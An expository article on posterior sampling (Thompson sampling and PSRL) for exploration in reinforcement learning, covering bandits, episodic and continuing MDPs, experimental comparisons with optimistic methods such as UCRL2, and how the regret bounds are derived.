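# Posterior sampling for exploration in reinforcement learning

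## Background: unknown environments, beliefs and Thompson's rule

Posterior sampling is a method of exploration for agents that learn by trial and error. The agent keeps a probability distribution over what its environment might be like. It draws one possibility from that distribution, acts for a while as if the draw were true, and then updates the distribution based on what happened. William R. Thompson proposed the idea in 1933 for choosing between two medical treatments. Researchers have since extended it to reinforcement learning, where an action can also change the situation the agent faces next.

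### Acting in an unknown environment

A reinforcement learning agent interacts with an environment it only partly knows and tries to earn as much reward as possible over time. The environment is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an episode is a stretch of interaction after which the environment returns to a starting state.

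*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses an online shop as its running example. This section uses a simplified version with invented numbers. A customer arrives with an empty cart, and the shop can suggest a notebook or a camera. If it suggests the notebook, the customer always buys it and leaves, for a profit of 2. If it suggests the camera, the customer adds it to the cart half the time and otherwise leaves with nothing. Once the camera is in the cart, the shop can send the customer to the checkout for a profit of 3, or suggest a lens, which the customer always buys, for a total profit of 8. The state is the contents of the cart, and each customer is one episode.

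The value V(s) of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there on if it acts well. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that first takes action a. The Bellman equation ties each value to the values of the states that can follow:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), with V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the value is zero once the episode is over. In tasks that never end, a discount factor below 1 multiplies V(s′). In the shop example, we can find the values by working backwards. A cart with a camera in it has value 8, the larger of 3 and 8. Suggesting the camera is therefore worth ½ · 8 + ½ · 0 = 4, compared with 2 for the notebook. The optimal policy is to suggest the camera and then the lens.

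If the agent knew all the numbers, that would just be planning. A learning agent doesn't know them and has to learn them from the same customers it is trying to sell to, which creates the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

### Greedy agents and dithering

The trade-off is easiest to see in the multi-armed bandit, a problem without states that is named after the slot machine. It has several arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 with some fixed, unknown probability and 0 otherwise. A greedy agent estimates each arm's success rate and pulls the arm with the highest estimate.

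Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) show in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* how this goes wrong with three arms whose true win rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The agent starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each. If it begins with the worst arm and wins twice, that arm's estimate rises while the others stay at 0.5, so the agent pulls the same arm again. Further pulls bring the estimate towards 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the agent can keep pulling the worst arm forever.

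The simplest cure is dithering, which keeps the greedy rule and adds random deviations one step at a time. Under epsilon-greedy exploration the agent takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random. Boltzmann exploration grades the randomness by estimated value, choosing action a in state s with probability

exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/T), where the sum runs over all actions b

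The temperature T sets how randomly the agent acts. The agent is greedy when T is near zero and chooses almost uniformly when T is very high. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the temperature is awkward to set and that experimenters generally lower it as learning proceeds. They also cite a comparison on random mazes in which Boltzmann exploration did best and epsilon-greedy worst.

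Neither rule accounts for how much the agent knows about each arm. Suppose, again following Russo and colleagues, that the agent has pulled arms 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and arm 3 only five times, with 2 successes. Arm 2 is almost certainly worse than arm 1, so pulling it again is wasteful, but arm 3 could well be the best. Epsilon-greedy divides its random pulls equally between arms 2 and 3. Boltzmann exploration is also equally likely to pull either one, at any temperature, if its estimates are plain averages, because both arms average 0.4. The more arms there are like arm 2, the more pulls the agent wastes.

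### Priors and posteriors

To tell arms 2 and 3 apart, the agent needs a record of its own uncertainty, which Bayesian statistics represents as a probability distribution. The prior is the distribution over an unknown quantity before the agent has seen any data, and the posterior is the distribution after it has taken the data into account. The agent computes the posterior with Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one.

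The Beta distribution, Beta(α, β), is a convenient way to represent a belief about a success rate θ. Its density is proportional to θ^(α−1) · (1 − θ)^(β−1). Updating the belief adds 1 to α after a success and 1 to β after a failure. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior. The mean is α/(α + β), and the distribution narrows as α and β grow. For more than two possible outcomes, such as several next states in an MDP, the Dirichlet distribution serves the same purpose, with one count per outcome.

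Starting from uniform priors, the agent's posterior for arm 1 is Beta(601, 401), with a standard deviation of about 0.015. For arm 3 it is Beta(3, 4), with a standard deviation of about 0.17. This spread measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and can be removed with data. Exploring cannot remove noise in the environment. An agent that knew arm 1's rate to be exactly 0.6 still could not predict the outcome of the next pull.

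### Thompson's rule

*On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another* (Thompson, 1933) deals with choosing between two treatments given small samples of results from each. Thompson suggested that the share of patients who get a treatment should equal the probability, given the results so far, that it is the better one. An experimenter could instead treat the two alike up to some point and then drop one entirely.

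Thompson (1935) restates his justification in *On the Theory of Apportionment*. Let P be the probability that treatment 1 is better, let Q = 1 − P, and let f be the share of patients who receive treatment 1. The risk of giving a patient treatment 1 when it is worse is Q · f, and the corresponding risk for treatment 2 is P · (1 − f). The two risks are equal exactly when f = P.

This argument from symmetry does not show that the rule is optimal. For the next patient alone, the rule is worse than the greedy choice of always giving the treatment that looks better. Its total risk is 2PQ, while the greedy choice has a risk equal to the smaller of P and Q, which is never more than 2PQ. Any advantage must come from the evidence the rule provides for treating later patients.

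The agent can apply the rule without computing P. It draws one success rate from each arm's posterior and pulls the arm with the highest draw. As Scott (2010) points out in *A modern Bayesian look at the multi-armed bandit*, one joint draw is enough because each arm is then chosen with exactly the posterior probability that it is the best. In this form the rule is called Thompson sampling, or probability matching.

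Take two arms with uniform priors. The agent has pulled each once, and the first gave a success and the second a failure. The posterior for the first is Beta(2, 1), with density 2x, and the posterior for the second is Beta(1, 2), with density 2(1 − y). If the first draw is x, the second falls below it with probability

∫₀ˣ 2(1 − y) dy = 2x − x²

Averaging this over the possible values of x gives the probability that Thompson sampling picks the first arm:

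∫₀¹ 2x · (2x − x²) dx = ∫₀¹ (4x² − 2x³) dx = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6

A greedy agent would pull the first arm every time. Thompson sampling pulls the second arm with probability 1/6, which seems reasonable for an arm with a single failure. Another success on the first arm would raise the probability of pulling it from 5/6 to 9/10, and a failure would lower it to 7/10.

The agent must draw a success *rate*, not a simulated result of the next pull. Russo and colleagues warn against confusing the two. If the agent compared simulated results and broke ties with a coin toss, it would choose the first arm in this example only two times in three. With this method, even an agent that knew the rates were exactly 0.6 and 0.4 would keep choosing the worse arm 40 percent of the time.

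Thompson made his draws with ball bearings, some of them dulled in a copper sulphate bath, which he shuffled in a triangular box cut from a cardboard lid. For the example above, his method uses two bright and two dull balls, lined up at random. Treatment 1 is chosen if a bright ball appears before two dull ones. That fails only when the first two balls are both dull, which has probability 2/4 · 1/3 = 1/6, in agreement with the integral. He then ran mock trials. When one treatment always failed and the other failed half the time, the draws selected the worse treatment in 5, 9, 7 and 5 out of 40 turns. With failure rates of 3/4 and 1/2, which are harder to tell apart, they selected it in 23 and 14 out of 100 turns. These were only a few runs on a device he called crude, but in all of them the better treatment was selected more often.

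Russo and colleagues calculate that Thompson sampling chooses the three arms with 600, 400 and 2 successes with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Each probability equals the arm's chance of being the best. In their simulations of arms with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the great majority of Thompson agents were pulling the best arm by the thousandth period.

### Regret, optimism and a long neglect

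The standard measure of an exploring agent's performance is regret, the reward it loses while learning compared with the optimal policy. In a bandit, the regret of each pull is the difference between the best arm's success rate and that of the arm pulled. An agent stuck on 0.7 when 0.9 is available loses 0.2 per pull, so its total regret grows linearly. For an MDP with episodes, *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) defines regret as the value of the optimal policy from the starting state minus the value of the policy the agent followed, summed over episodes. A shop that always suggests notebooks has a regret of 4 − 2 = 2 per customer. Regret depends on the environment, so an analyst can either hold the environment fixed or average over environments drawn from the prior, which gives the Bayesian regret.

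The main rival to Thompson's rule is optimism: act as if each uncertain option were as good as the data plausibly allow. For bandits the best-known version is the upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, which pulls the arm with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t counts all pulls so far and n counts the pulls of that arm. The three arms above score about 0.72, 0.52 and 2.14. (No success rate can exceed 1, so the bound for arm 3 is very loose after five pulls.) An optimistic agent therefore tries arm 3 next for certain, where a Thompson agent does so with probability 0.18. In an MDP, optimism means planning in the most favourable model that the data leave plausible.

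Optimistic methods had strong regret guarantees, but for decades Thompson sampling had almost none. Researchers rediscovered it several times but otherwise largely ignored it until two empirical studies drew attention to it. In 2010, Scott argued that it was a practical tool for experiments on websites. A year later, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, Chapelle and Li attributed the method's unpopularity to the missing theory and tested it on choosing advertisements. Its regret was 3.72 percent at its best setting, against 4.14 for an optimistic method, 4.98 for epsilon-greedy and 31.95 for random choice. The users, pages and ads in that test were real, but the clicks were simulated. A purely greedy agent had a regret of 5.00 percent, perhaps because the changing stream of users provided some exploration. The result is therefore better evidence that Thompson sampling can compete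 with optimism than that advertisers badly need to explore. It still prompted a surge of interest, and proofs soon followed.

In a bandit problem, pulling one arm does not change what the next pull offers, so the agent can make a fresh draw before every pull without losing anything. In the shop, however, a suggestion can change what is available next. Suppose the agent has learned about the notebook and the camera but has never suggested the lens. It values the camera at ½ · 3 = 1.5, less than the notebook's 2. To discover the lens, it must suggest the camera at an apparent loss and then, if the customer takes it, suggest the lens. If it makes a new draw between these steps, it may put the camera in the cart and then, acting on the new draw, send the customer to the checkout without suggesting the lens. Exploration that carries a plan through several steps is called deep exploration, and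 Thompson's rule for bandits does not cover it. Applying the rule to MDPs, as Strens did in 2000, therefore requires deciding what the agent should sample and how long it should act on that sample before drawing again.

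## Sampling a model and acting on it for an episode

*A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000) introduced a method called Bayesian Dynamic Programming. The agent samples a complete MDP, with a value for every transition probability and expected reward, and acts on it until the episode ends. Osband and colleagues later renamed the method posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) to distinguish it from the Bayes-optimal policy. That policy has the highest expected reward given the prior, counting the value of what the agent will learn along the way, and PSRL neither computes nor directly approximates it.

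### The algorithm

For every state and action, the agent keeps a count of how often each next state has followed, along with the number, sum and sum of squares of the rewards. An episode then runs as follows:

1. Combine the counts with the prior to get a posterior over MDPs.
2. Draw one MDP from the posterior.
3. Solve the drawn MDP by dynamic programming, which means applying the Bellman equation over and over until the Q-values settle.
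4. Take the action with the highest of these Q-values in each state until the episode ends.
5. Add the new observations to the counts and discard the drawn MDP.

In *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999) had already shown how to break a posterior over infinitely many MDPs into manageable parts. The transition probabilities for one state and one action form a row of the model. If the prior treats the rows as independent, the posterior does too, so the agent can keep one Dirichlet distribution per row and update and sample each row separately.

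In this example, the agent is learning the row for suggesting a camera in the online shop and, for simplicity, already knows everything else about the shop. It has suggested the camera ten times. Eight customers left with nothing and two put the camera in the cart. The true chance that a customer puts it in the cart is one half, so two or fewer out of ten would happen only about one time in 18. A uniform prior over the two outcomes is Dirichlet(1, 1), and adding the counts gives a posterior of Dirichlet(9, 3). Under this posterior, the probability that the camera goes into the cart has a mean of 3/12 = 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.12.

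To sample the row, the agent draws one number from a gamma distribution with shape 9 and another from a gamma distribution with shape 3, then divides each by their sum. If the numbers are 8.5 and 4.0, the row is (0.68, 0.32). A cart with a camera is worth 8, so in this model suggesting the camera is worth 0.32 · 8 = 2.56, more than the notebook's 2. The agent suggests the camera to the next customer and, if the customer takes it, suggests the lens. With a draw of (0.81, 0.19), the camera would be worth only 1.52, and the agent would suggest the notebook. The agent suggests the camera whenever the sampled probability that the customer takes it exceeds 0.25, which happens in about 46 percent of draws.

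A greedy agent that planned with the observed frequency of 2 in 10 would value the camera at 1.6 and suggest the notebook to every customer from then on.

Rows in larger problems have many more entries, and one of Strens's test problems has 264 states. Suppose an agent with a uniform prior has seen ten transitions from one state and action, all to the same two next states. Its posterior would still give the other 262 states 96 percent of the probability, because each contributes one count to a total of 274. Strens therefore simplified the posterior so that the agent considers only the next states it has already seen and one unseen state picked at random. With counts of 8 and 2, the row becomes Dirichlet(9, 3, 1), and the unseen state gets 1/13 of the probability on average. Strens conceded that this restricted set of models may not contain the true posterior, but the set grows as the agent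 discovers new next states.

Strens assumed that rewards were normally distributed. The agent first draws the standard deviation σ, then draws the mean from a normal distribution centred on the average reward so far, with standard deviation σ/√n after n observations. Solving the drawn MDP takes the most computation. Strens reduced this computation by starting from the values for the best-fitting model and by using prioritized sweeping, which first updates the states whose values are likely to change most.

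### Why keep one hypothesis

Bayesian agents for MDPs existed before Strens, but they resampled as often as possible. *Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) uses no model and instead keeps a probability distribution over the Q-value of each action in each state. In one version, called Q-value sampling, the agent applies Thompson's rule at every step by drawing a new Q-value for each available action and taking the action with the highest draw. This method treats the Q-values as independent, although the Bellman equation relates them.

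They also pointed out that Q-value sampling considers how likely an action is to be the best but not how much better it might be. Their alternative adds a bonus to each action's expected Q-value, equal to the expected gain from learning its true value. Suppose the best-looking action is known to be worth 2, and another is worth 4 with probability 0.3 and 0.5 otherwise. The uncertain action has an expected value of 1.55. With probability 0.3, learning its true value would make the agent switch to it and gain 2, so the bonus is 0.6. The total is 2.15, which exceeds 2, so the agent tries the uncertain action. On a maze task, the best version of this method collected 818 in the first 20,000 steps, while Q-value sampling collected at most 133. This is only weak evidence against redrawing at every step, because the results also depended a good deal on how the agent updated its Q-value distributions.

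The 1999 agent of Dearden and colleagues did learn a model. It sampled many MDPs at once, solved them all, and used the spread of their Q-values to compute the same bonus. To keep the samples in line with the latest data, it could draw and solve new MDPs at every step, reweight the old ones, or repair them by redrawing only the row it had just observed. Drawing new MDPs worked best on a maze with 56 states but took about ten times as much computation as repair. In all three versions, the agent combined the samples to choose its actions, so it never followed the plan from any single sample.

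Strens argued that this gives up consistent exploration. An agent that keeps one hypothesis for several steps can test it through a coherent course of action before generating another. The shop agent needs this consistency to discover the lens. The advantage grows with the length of the plan. Suppose an agent must make four moves in a row to reach an unexplored state, and half of its draws favour going there. It completes the sequence on half of its attempts if it keeps one draw throughout each attempt, but on only one in 16 if it makes an independent draw before every move.

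Keeping a hypothesis for the whole episode also reduces computation, since the agent solves only one MDP per episode. Strens considered drawing several MDPs and combining them by averaging their values, voting, or taking the highest prediction, but warned that this might spoil the consistency.

### Chain, Loop and Maze

Strens tested the method on three problems that Dearden and colleagues had used in 1998. Each rewards an agent for getting past an easy but inferior strategy.

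- In Chain, five states stand in a row. Moving forward earns nothing until the last state, where the same action earns 10 each time. The other action earns 2 and returns the agent to the first state. With probability 0.2 the agent slips and does the opposite of what it chose.
- In Loop, two loops of five steps share a starting state. One pays 1 per lap whatever the agent does along the way. The other pays 2, but a wrong action partway round usually sends the agent back to the start with nothing.
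- In Maze, the agent collects up to three flags and earns one point for each when it reaches the goal. There are 33 locations and 8 combinations of collected flags, which makes 264 states. The agent slips sideways with probability 0.1.

Strens measured the reward collected during learning and averaged it over 256 runs for Chain and Loop, with phases of 1,000 steps, and over 16 runs for Maze, with phases of 20,000 steps. The main competing method, heuristic dynamic programming, also learned a model. It planned with the best-fitting estimates and sometimes took the action it had tried least in the current state, doing so less often as the number of tries grew. Semi-uniform Q-learning had no model and explored by occasionally taking random actions. Strens reprinted the value-of-information results from 1998.

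| Problem | Phase | Semi-uniform Q-learning | Value of information | Heuristic dynamic programming | Bayesian Dynamic Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 1594 | 1697 | 2855 | 3158 |
| Chain | 2 | 1597 | 2417 | 3450 | 3611 |
| Chain | 8 | 1602 | – | 3635 | 3643 |
| Loop | 1 | 337 | 326 | 314 | 377 |
| Loop | 2 | 392 | 340 | 376 | 397.5 |
| Loop | 8 | 399.4 | – | 394 | 399.5 |
| Maze | 1 | 655 | 818 | 1508 | 750 |
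| Maze | 2 | 1135 | 1100 | 1800 | 1763 |
| Maze | 8 | 1147 | – | 1856 | 1864 |

The optimal policy for Chain earns 3677 per phase on average, and always returning to the first state earns about 1603. Q-learning scored almost the same as the second strategy, so it was stuck on that strategy even after eight phases. Strens's agent earned 3158 in the first phase, 86 percent of the optimum. Heuristic dynamic programming, which also uses a model, earned 2855, about four fifths of the way from Q-learning's score to that of Strens's agent. Most of the agent's lead over Q-learning therefore comes from having a model, and the benefit of posterior sampling should be judged by the difference between 3158 and 2855, each with a stated margin of about 30.

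In Maze the method at first did much worse than its rival, scoring 750 against 1508. It had nearly caught up by the second phase (1763 against 1800) and was slightly ahead by the eighth (1864 against 1856). The slow start is likely due to Maze having over a thousand state-action pairs. Each newly sampled model probably gave some of the untried pairs high rewards, so the agent tried them. The start was slow even though Strens had told the agent which states could follow which. At a lead of 8 points per phase, the agent would need about a hundred phases to recover what it lost in the first two.

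The reprinted scores need some caution because tuning could account for a good part of the difference between methods from different papers. In the 1998 tests, semi-uniform Q-learning collected 105 in the first phase of Maze, while Strens's own version, with different settings, collected 655. Strens also stated, without formal proof, that the method always converges to the optimal policy in an unchanging environment with discrete states. In 2013, Osband and colleagues proved a regret bound for the method, which they described as having been mainly a heuristic until then.

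### When there are no episodes

Many tasks, such as controlling a factory robot or managing a server queue, are never reset to a starting state, so no episode boundaries mark when the agent should sample a new model. Regret must also be redefined as the best long-run average reward per step minus the reward the agent receives, summed over all steps. A sampling schedule is good if this sum grows more slowly than the number of steps, because the average loss per step then shrinks to zero.

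No schedule can achieve that if one wrong step can trap the agent forever. The proofs therefore assume a weakly communicating MDP, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, except for states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. *No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2025) notes that results for tasks without episodes still depend on structural assumptions like this one.

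**Fixed intervals.** Strens suggested drawing every N steps, with N close to the number of steps the agent needs to plan ahead. In Maze the agent drew whenever it returned to the start, and also every 24 steps in case it never got back. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, explain that the agent may never learn the optimal policy if the interval is too short, and wastes time on outdated draws if it is too long. Even with a well-chosen interval, the agent can lose reward each time it switches policy, and losses at regular intervals add up to regret that grows linearly. The available guarantee therefore compares the agent only with policies that plan no further ahead than the interval. That may be enough where the task has a natural cycle, such as planning a power plant's production by the day.

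Optimistic algorithms such as UCRL2 let the intervals between policy changes grow. The agent keeps its policy until its visits to some state-action pair have doubled since the policy began. A pair's count can double only about log₂ T times in T steps, so the number of switches grows very slowly.

Osband and colleagues applied this rule to PSRL and tested it on RiverSwim, a chain of six states. Swimming left with the current always succeeds and leads to a small reward, while swimming right often fails but leads to a much larger one. Over 10,000 steps without resets, PSRL had a regret of 106, compared with 3,640 for UCRL2. On randomly generated MDPs, PSRL had a regret of 7,300 and UCRL2 had 113,000.

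These results came without a proof, and the first attempted proof for this kind of schedule failed. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári proposed Lazy PSRL, in which the agent draws a new model once its uncertainty has shrunk enough. Their argument relied on the sampled and true environments having the same distribution, given the data, at the moment of a draw. The sampled model is then too good as often as it is too bad, so the errors cancel on average. Osband and Van Roy showed that this argument fails when the length of the interval between draws depends on what happens during it.

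Osband and Van Roy's counterexample has one state and one action, with a reward that is either always 1 or always 0, each equally likely. The agent samples a new model after its first reward of 1 or after 1,000 steps. With probability ¼, the true reward is 0 and the sampled reward is 1, so the agent overestimates the reward for all 1,000 steps. It is equally likely to sample 0 when the true reward is 1, but then it corrects the error after one step. Over 1,000 steps, the total sampled reward therefore exceeds the total true reward by 249.75 on average, while the proof required an average difference of zero. Lazy PSRL's regret bound might still be true, but Osband and Van Roy recommended treating it as a conjecture.

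**Dynamic episodes.** Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, repaired the argument with a second stopping rule. Their agent draws again when a visit count more than doubles or when the current episode has become one step longer than the previous one. At the time of a draw the agent knows how long the last episode was, so it also knows a limit on the next one, and this is what the proof had lacked. They proved that in T steps the Bayesian regret is at most of order

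H · S · √(A · T), up to logarithmic factors

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and H limits how much the starting state can matter to long-run reward. The agent does not need to know H or T in advance. *Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adapts the same schedule to environments with infinitely many states.

The extra rule also seems to help in practice. In 100,000-step simulations averaged over 500 runs, dynamic episodes gave lower regret than Lazy PSRL and UCRL2 on both RiverSwim and random MDPs. A method that samples a new model whenever the agent returns to one chosen state did slightly better on RiverSwim when that state was the left bank, but much worse when it was the third state. An agent in an unknown environment cannot tell which state to choose.

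However, dynamic episodes can end too soon early in learning. An untried action has a visit count of zero, so trying it once ends the episode. In the shop, an agent that suggested the camera for the first time would have to sample a new model before it could suggest the lens.

In *Posterior Sampling for Large Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Theocharous, Wen and colleagues (2017) avoided visit counts because an agent in a very large environment may rarely see the same state twice. Their agent instead samples a new model on a fixed schedule, at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, or 17 times in 100,000 steps. They proved that regret grows roughly with √T, assuming that a single number determines the whole environment, the transition probabilities vary smoothly with that number, and the posterior narrows quickly enough.

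They then built a version of RiverSwim with two candidate models that agree near the left bank but whose optimal policies swim in opposite directions there. An agent that frequently switched between the models went back and forth without learning which was true. With the fixed schedule, the agent kept swimming long enough to find out, and it clearly outperformed agents that used dynamic episodes or sampled a new model at every step.

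**Random resampling.** In *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments*, Xu, Dong and Van Roy (2022) have the agent choose a discount factor γ, plan with it, and draw a new MDP with probability 1 − γ at each step. The probability that the agent is still following the current draw after h steps is γ^h, which is also the weight that discounting gives to a reward h steps ahead. The undiscounted sum of rewards until the next draw therefore has the same expected value as the discounted return. With γ = 0.99, the agent keeps each draw for 100 steps on average.

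A fixed γ does not guarantee that the loss per step shrinks to zero, since the agent keeps planning over the same limited horizon. Xu and colleagues instead set 1 − γ = √(SA/T), so with six states, two actions and 100,000 steps, the agent draws a new model about every 91 steps. With this choice, they proved a bound of the same form as the one for dynamic episodes, with H replaced by a measure of how long it takes to estimate a policy's average reward. If T is unknown, the agent can reset γ each time the elapsed time doubles.

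On the standard RiverSwim, with separate unknowns for every state and action, random resampling matched dynamic episodes and had far lower regret than the fixed timetable. This reverses the result of Theocharous and colleagues, probably because the tasks differ. One long swim is enough to tell two candidate models apart, so the agent has little need for another draw. When there are many separate unknowns, a single draw can be wrong in many places, and on the fixed timetable the agent keeps a late draw for about as long as it has already been learning.

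Random resampling also needs no visit counts, so it works with neural networks. Xu and colleagues added it to bootstrapped DQN, an agent that samples a value estimate rather than a model. They tested the agent on a version of RiverSwim where it sees a list of features instead of a numbered state. With γ fixed at 0.99, the agent's regret grew more and more slowly, while an epsilon-greedy agent's regret kept growing linearly. The fixed γ did no visible harm, perhaps because swimming right is the best policy in RiverSwim with or without discounting.

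## Why sampling works: regret guarantees

A PSRL agent explores only because the models it samples differ from one draw to the next. Osband and colleagues were the first to prove that this variation is enough to keep regret low. Their proof relies on a symmetry between the sampled model and the true one.

### The true model and the sampled model

Suppose the true MDP, M, is a draw from the agent's prior. At the start of each episode, the agent samples an MDP, M′, from the posterior for M. Given the history, M and M′ therefore have the same distribution. They are usually different MDPs, but any quantity that depends only on the MDP and the history has the same expected value for both.

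Let π be the optimal policy for M and π′ the optimal policy for M′, and let V(M, π) be the expected reward from following π for one episode in M. The agent follows π′ in the real environment, so its regret for the episode is V(M, π) − V(M, π′). This is hard to analyse directly, because nobody knows π. Osband and colleagues add and subtract V(M′, π′):

regret = [V(M, π) − V(M′, π′)] + [V(M′, π′) − V(M, π′)]

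The first bracket is the best achievable value in M minus the best achievable value in M′. It averages to zero because M and M′ have the same distribution. The remaining term does not depend on the unknown optimal policy. It is the difference between the chosen policy's value in the sampled model and its actual value. Russo and Van Roy had already used this identity for bandits in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013).

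After ten camera suggestions in the online shop, the agent's posterior for p, the probability that a customer adds the camera to the cart, has a mean of 0.25. The optimal value is the larger of 2 and 8p, which averages 2.39 over the posterior. The agent expects to earn 2 whichever product it suggests, because suggesting the notebook earns 2 and suggesting the camera earns 8 · 0.25 = 2 on average. Its expected regret for the next customer is therefore 0.39. The sampled model's predicted earnings also average 2.39, so they exceed the agent's expected earnings by the same 0.39.

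All of that excess comes from draws above 0.25, when the agent suggests the camera. When the draw is lower, the agent suggests the notebook, predicts 2 and earns 2. The prediction can be wrong only when the agent tries the uncertain option, and the customer's response then helps correct it.

### From prediction errors to a bound

The proof then splits the prediction error over the steps of the episode. Suppose that in the sampled model the camera goes into the cart with probability 0.6 and that cart is worth 10, while the true figures are 0.5 and 8. The agent predicts 6 and earns 4 on average. The wrong probability accounts for (0.6 − 0.5) · 10 = 1 of the difference of 2. The other 1 arises one step later, because the agent reaches the cart half the time and overvalues it by 2, which adds 0.5 · (10 − 8) = 1.

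In general, the prediction error is the expected sum, over the steps of the episode, of

(r′ − r) + Σ (P′ − P) · V′

where r′ and P′ are the sampled reward and transition probabilities for the current state and action, r and P are the true ones, and V′ is the sampled model's value for each possible next state. Each term is called a Bellman error. The sum covers only states that the agent visits in the real environment, so every error occurs where the agent is about to collect data.

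After n visits to a state-action pair, the absolute differences between the observed frequencies of next states and their true probabilities add up to at most about √(S/n) over all S states. Osband and colleagues consider the set of all MDPs this close to the data. The true MDP almost always belongs to this set. Because the set depends only on the history, the sampled MDP belongs to it just as often. Only the proof uses the set, so the agent never has to compute it.

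Let H now stand for the number of steps in an episode. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value exceeds H, so each Bellman error is at most about H · √(S/n). The sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is less than 2√n, which means that a hundred visits to one pair cost at most 20 times as much as the first. The total is largest when the agent spreads its T steps evenly over all SA pairs:

H · √S · SA · 2√(T/SA) = 2 · H · S · √(A · T)

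Osband and colleagues proved this bound on PSRL's Bayesian regret, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. It holds for any prior and implies that the average regret per step shrinks to zero.

The bound is a poor forecast of actual regret. For a problem with six states, two actions and 20-step episodes, the constants from the proof give a bound of about 318,000 over 10,000 steps, although the agent cannot lose more than 10,000 in that time. The bound only drops below the most the agent could lose after roughly 16 million steps. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026), a study of posterior sampling for an online retailer, reports a similar mismatch with a bound from information theory. That bound was about 660,000 over 500 seasons, while PSRL's regret averaged 109 over the prior.

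### What the bound promises for one environment

The cancellation holds only on average over the prior. In the actual shop, half of all customers put the camera in the cart. After its unlucky run of ten, the agent still suggests the notebook with probability 0.54 and loses 2 whenever it does. Its expected regret for the next customer is therefore about 1.1, nearly three times the 0.39 calculated from its posterior. The sampled models predict earnings of 2.39 on average, while the agent actually earns 2.91 on average.

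Osband and colleagues derive a partial guarantee. Suppose the prior gives a probability of 1/100 to a group of environments that includes the true one. Bayesian regret is an average over the whole prior, and regret is never negative, so the average regret within the group can be at most 100 times the Bayesian regret. The group's average regret therefore still grows no faster than about √T.

Under a continuous prior such as the Dirichlet, every individual MDP has probability zero. The guarantee then covers groups of MDPs but not each member, so the agent may do badly in some environments, as long as they are rare under the prior. A particular environment can also be easier than average. In the retail study, regret was 37 for the baseline environment, about a third of the average over the prior.

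A worst-case (minimax) bound holds for every environment in a class. It therefore implies the same Bayesian bound for every prior over that class, but a Bayesian bound does not imply a worst-case one.

### RiverSwim and random MDPs

Osband and colleagues also compared PSRL with UCRL2, whose regret bound is of the same order, on episodic tasks. For each state and action, UCRL2 computes a range of plausible rewards and transition probabilities, then plans with the most favourable combination. In RiverSwim, where the agent returned to the left bank every 20 steps, PSRL had a total regret of 68.8 over 500 episodes and UCRL2 had 1,260. On random MDPs with ten states and five actions, PSRL had a regret of about 10,400 and UCRL2 about 59,200.

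The random MDPs came from PSRL's own prior, so that test favoured it. Their rewards were also not limited to the range from 0 to 1, which UCRL2 normally assumes, and this may also have hurt UCRL2. RiverSwim did not come from the prior, yet PSRL led by a factor of 18 there, compared with 6 on the random MDPs. The 2013 proof could not explain why two algorithms with similar bounds performed so differently.

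### Why sampling beat tractable optimism

Osband and Van Roy (2017) offered an explanation in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, first extending the 2013 argument to optimistic algorithms in general. If an optimistic algorithm plans over a confidence set of MDPs and has a regret bound based on that set, PSRL's Bayesian regret is at most about twice that bound. This applies even to algorithms not yet invented, because PSRL doesn't use the confidence set. By contrast, any weakness in the set directly affects the optimistic agent's behaviour.

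UCRL2's main weakness is that it treats each state and action separately. In one of Osband and Van Roy's examples, a starting state leads with equal probability to one of many other states. Half of these give a reward of 1 and half give 0, so the expected reward per episode is 0.5. Suppose there are 100 such states and the agent has visited each about ten times. If it treats each observed reward as a measurement with a standard deviation of 1, its estimate of each state's reward has a standard error of about 0.3.

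An optimistic agent that raises every reward by two standard deviations values the episode at 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, more than any episode can return. It plans as if all 100 reward estimates were far too low at once, which is extremely unlikely. PSRL draws the 100 rewards independently, so some are too high and others too low. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.3/√100 = 0.03, so the sampled value stays close to 0.5.

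The separate ranges form a box, and the plausible combinations form an ellipsoid inside it. The corners of the box extend beyond the ellipsoid by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of states. A similar excess builds up over an episode if the agent assumes the best at every step.

A better confidence set would exclude the corners, but planning over it may be too hard. In linear bandits, where rewards depend on a few shared unknown weights, finding the best option over an ellipsoid can be NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Practical optimistic algorithms for these problems use a box instead, which increases regret. PSRL only has to solve one ordinary MDP per episode. Osband and Van Roy argued that any optimistic algorithm as statistically efficient as PSRL would probably be computationally intractable.

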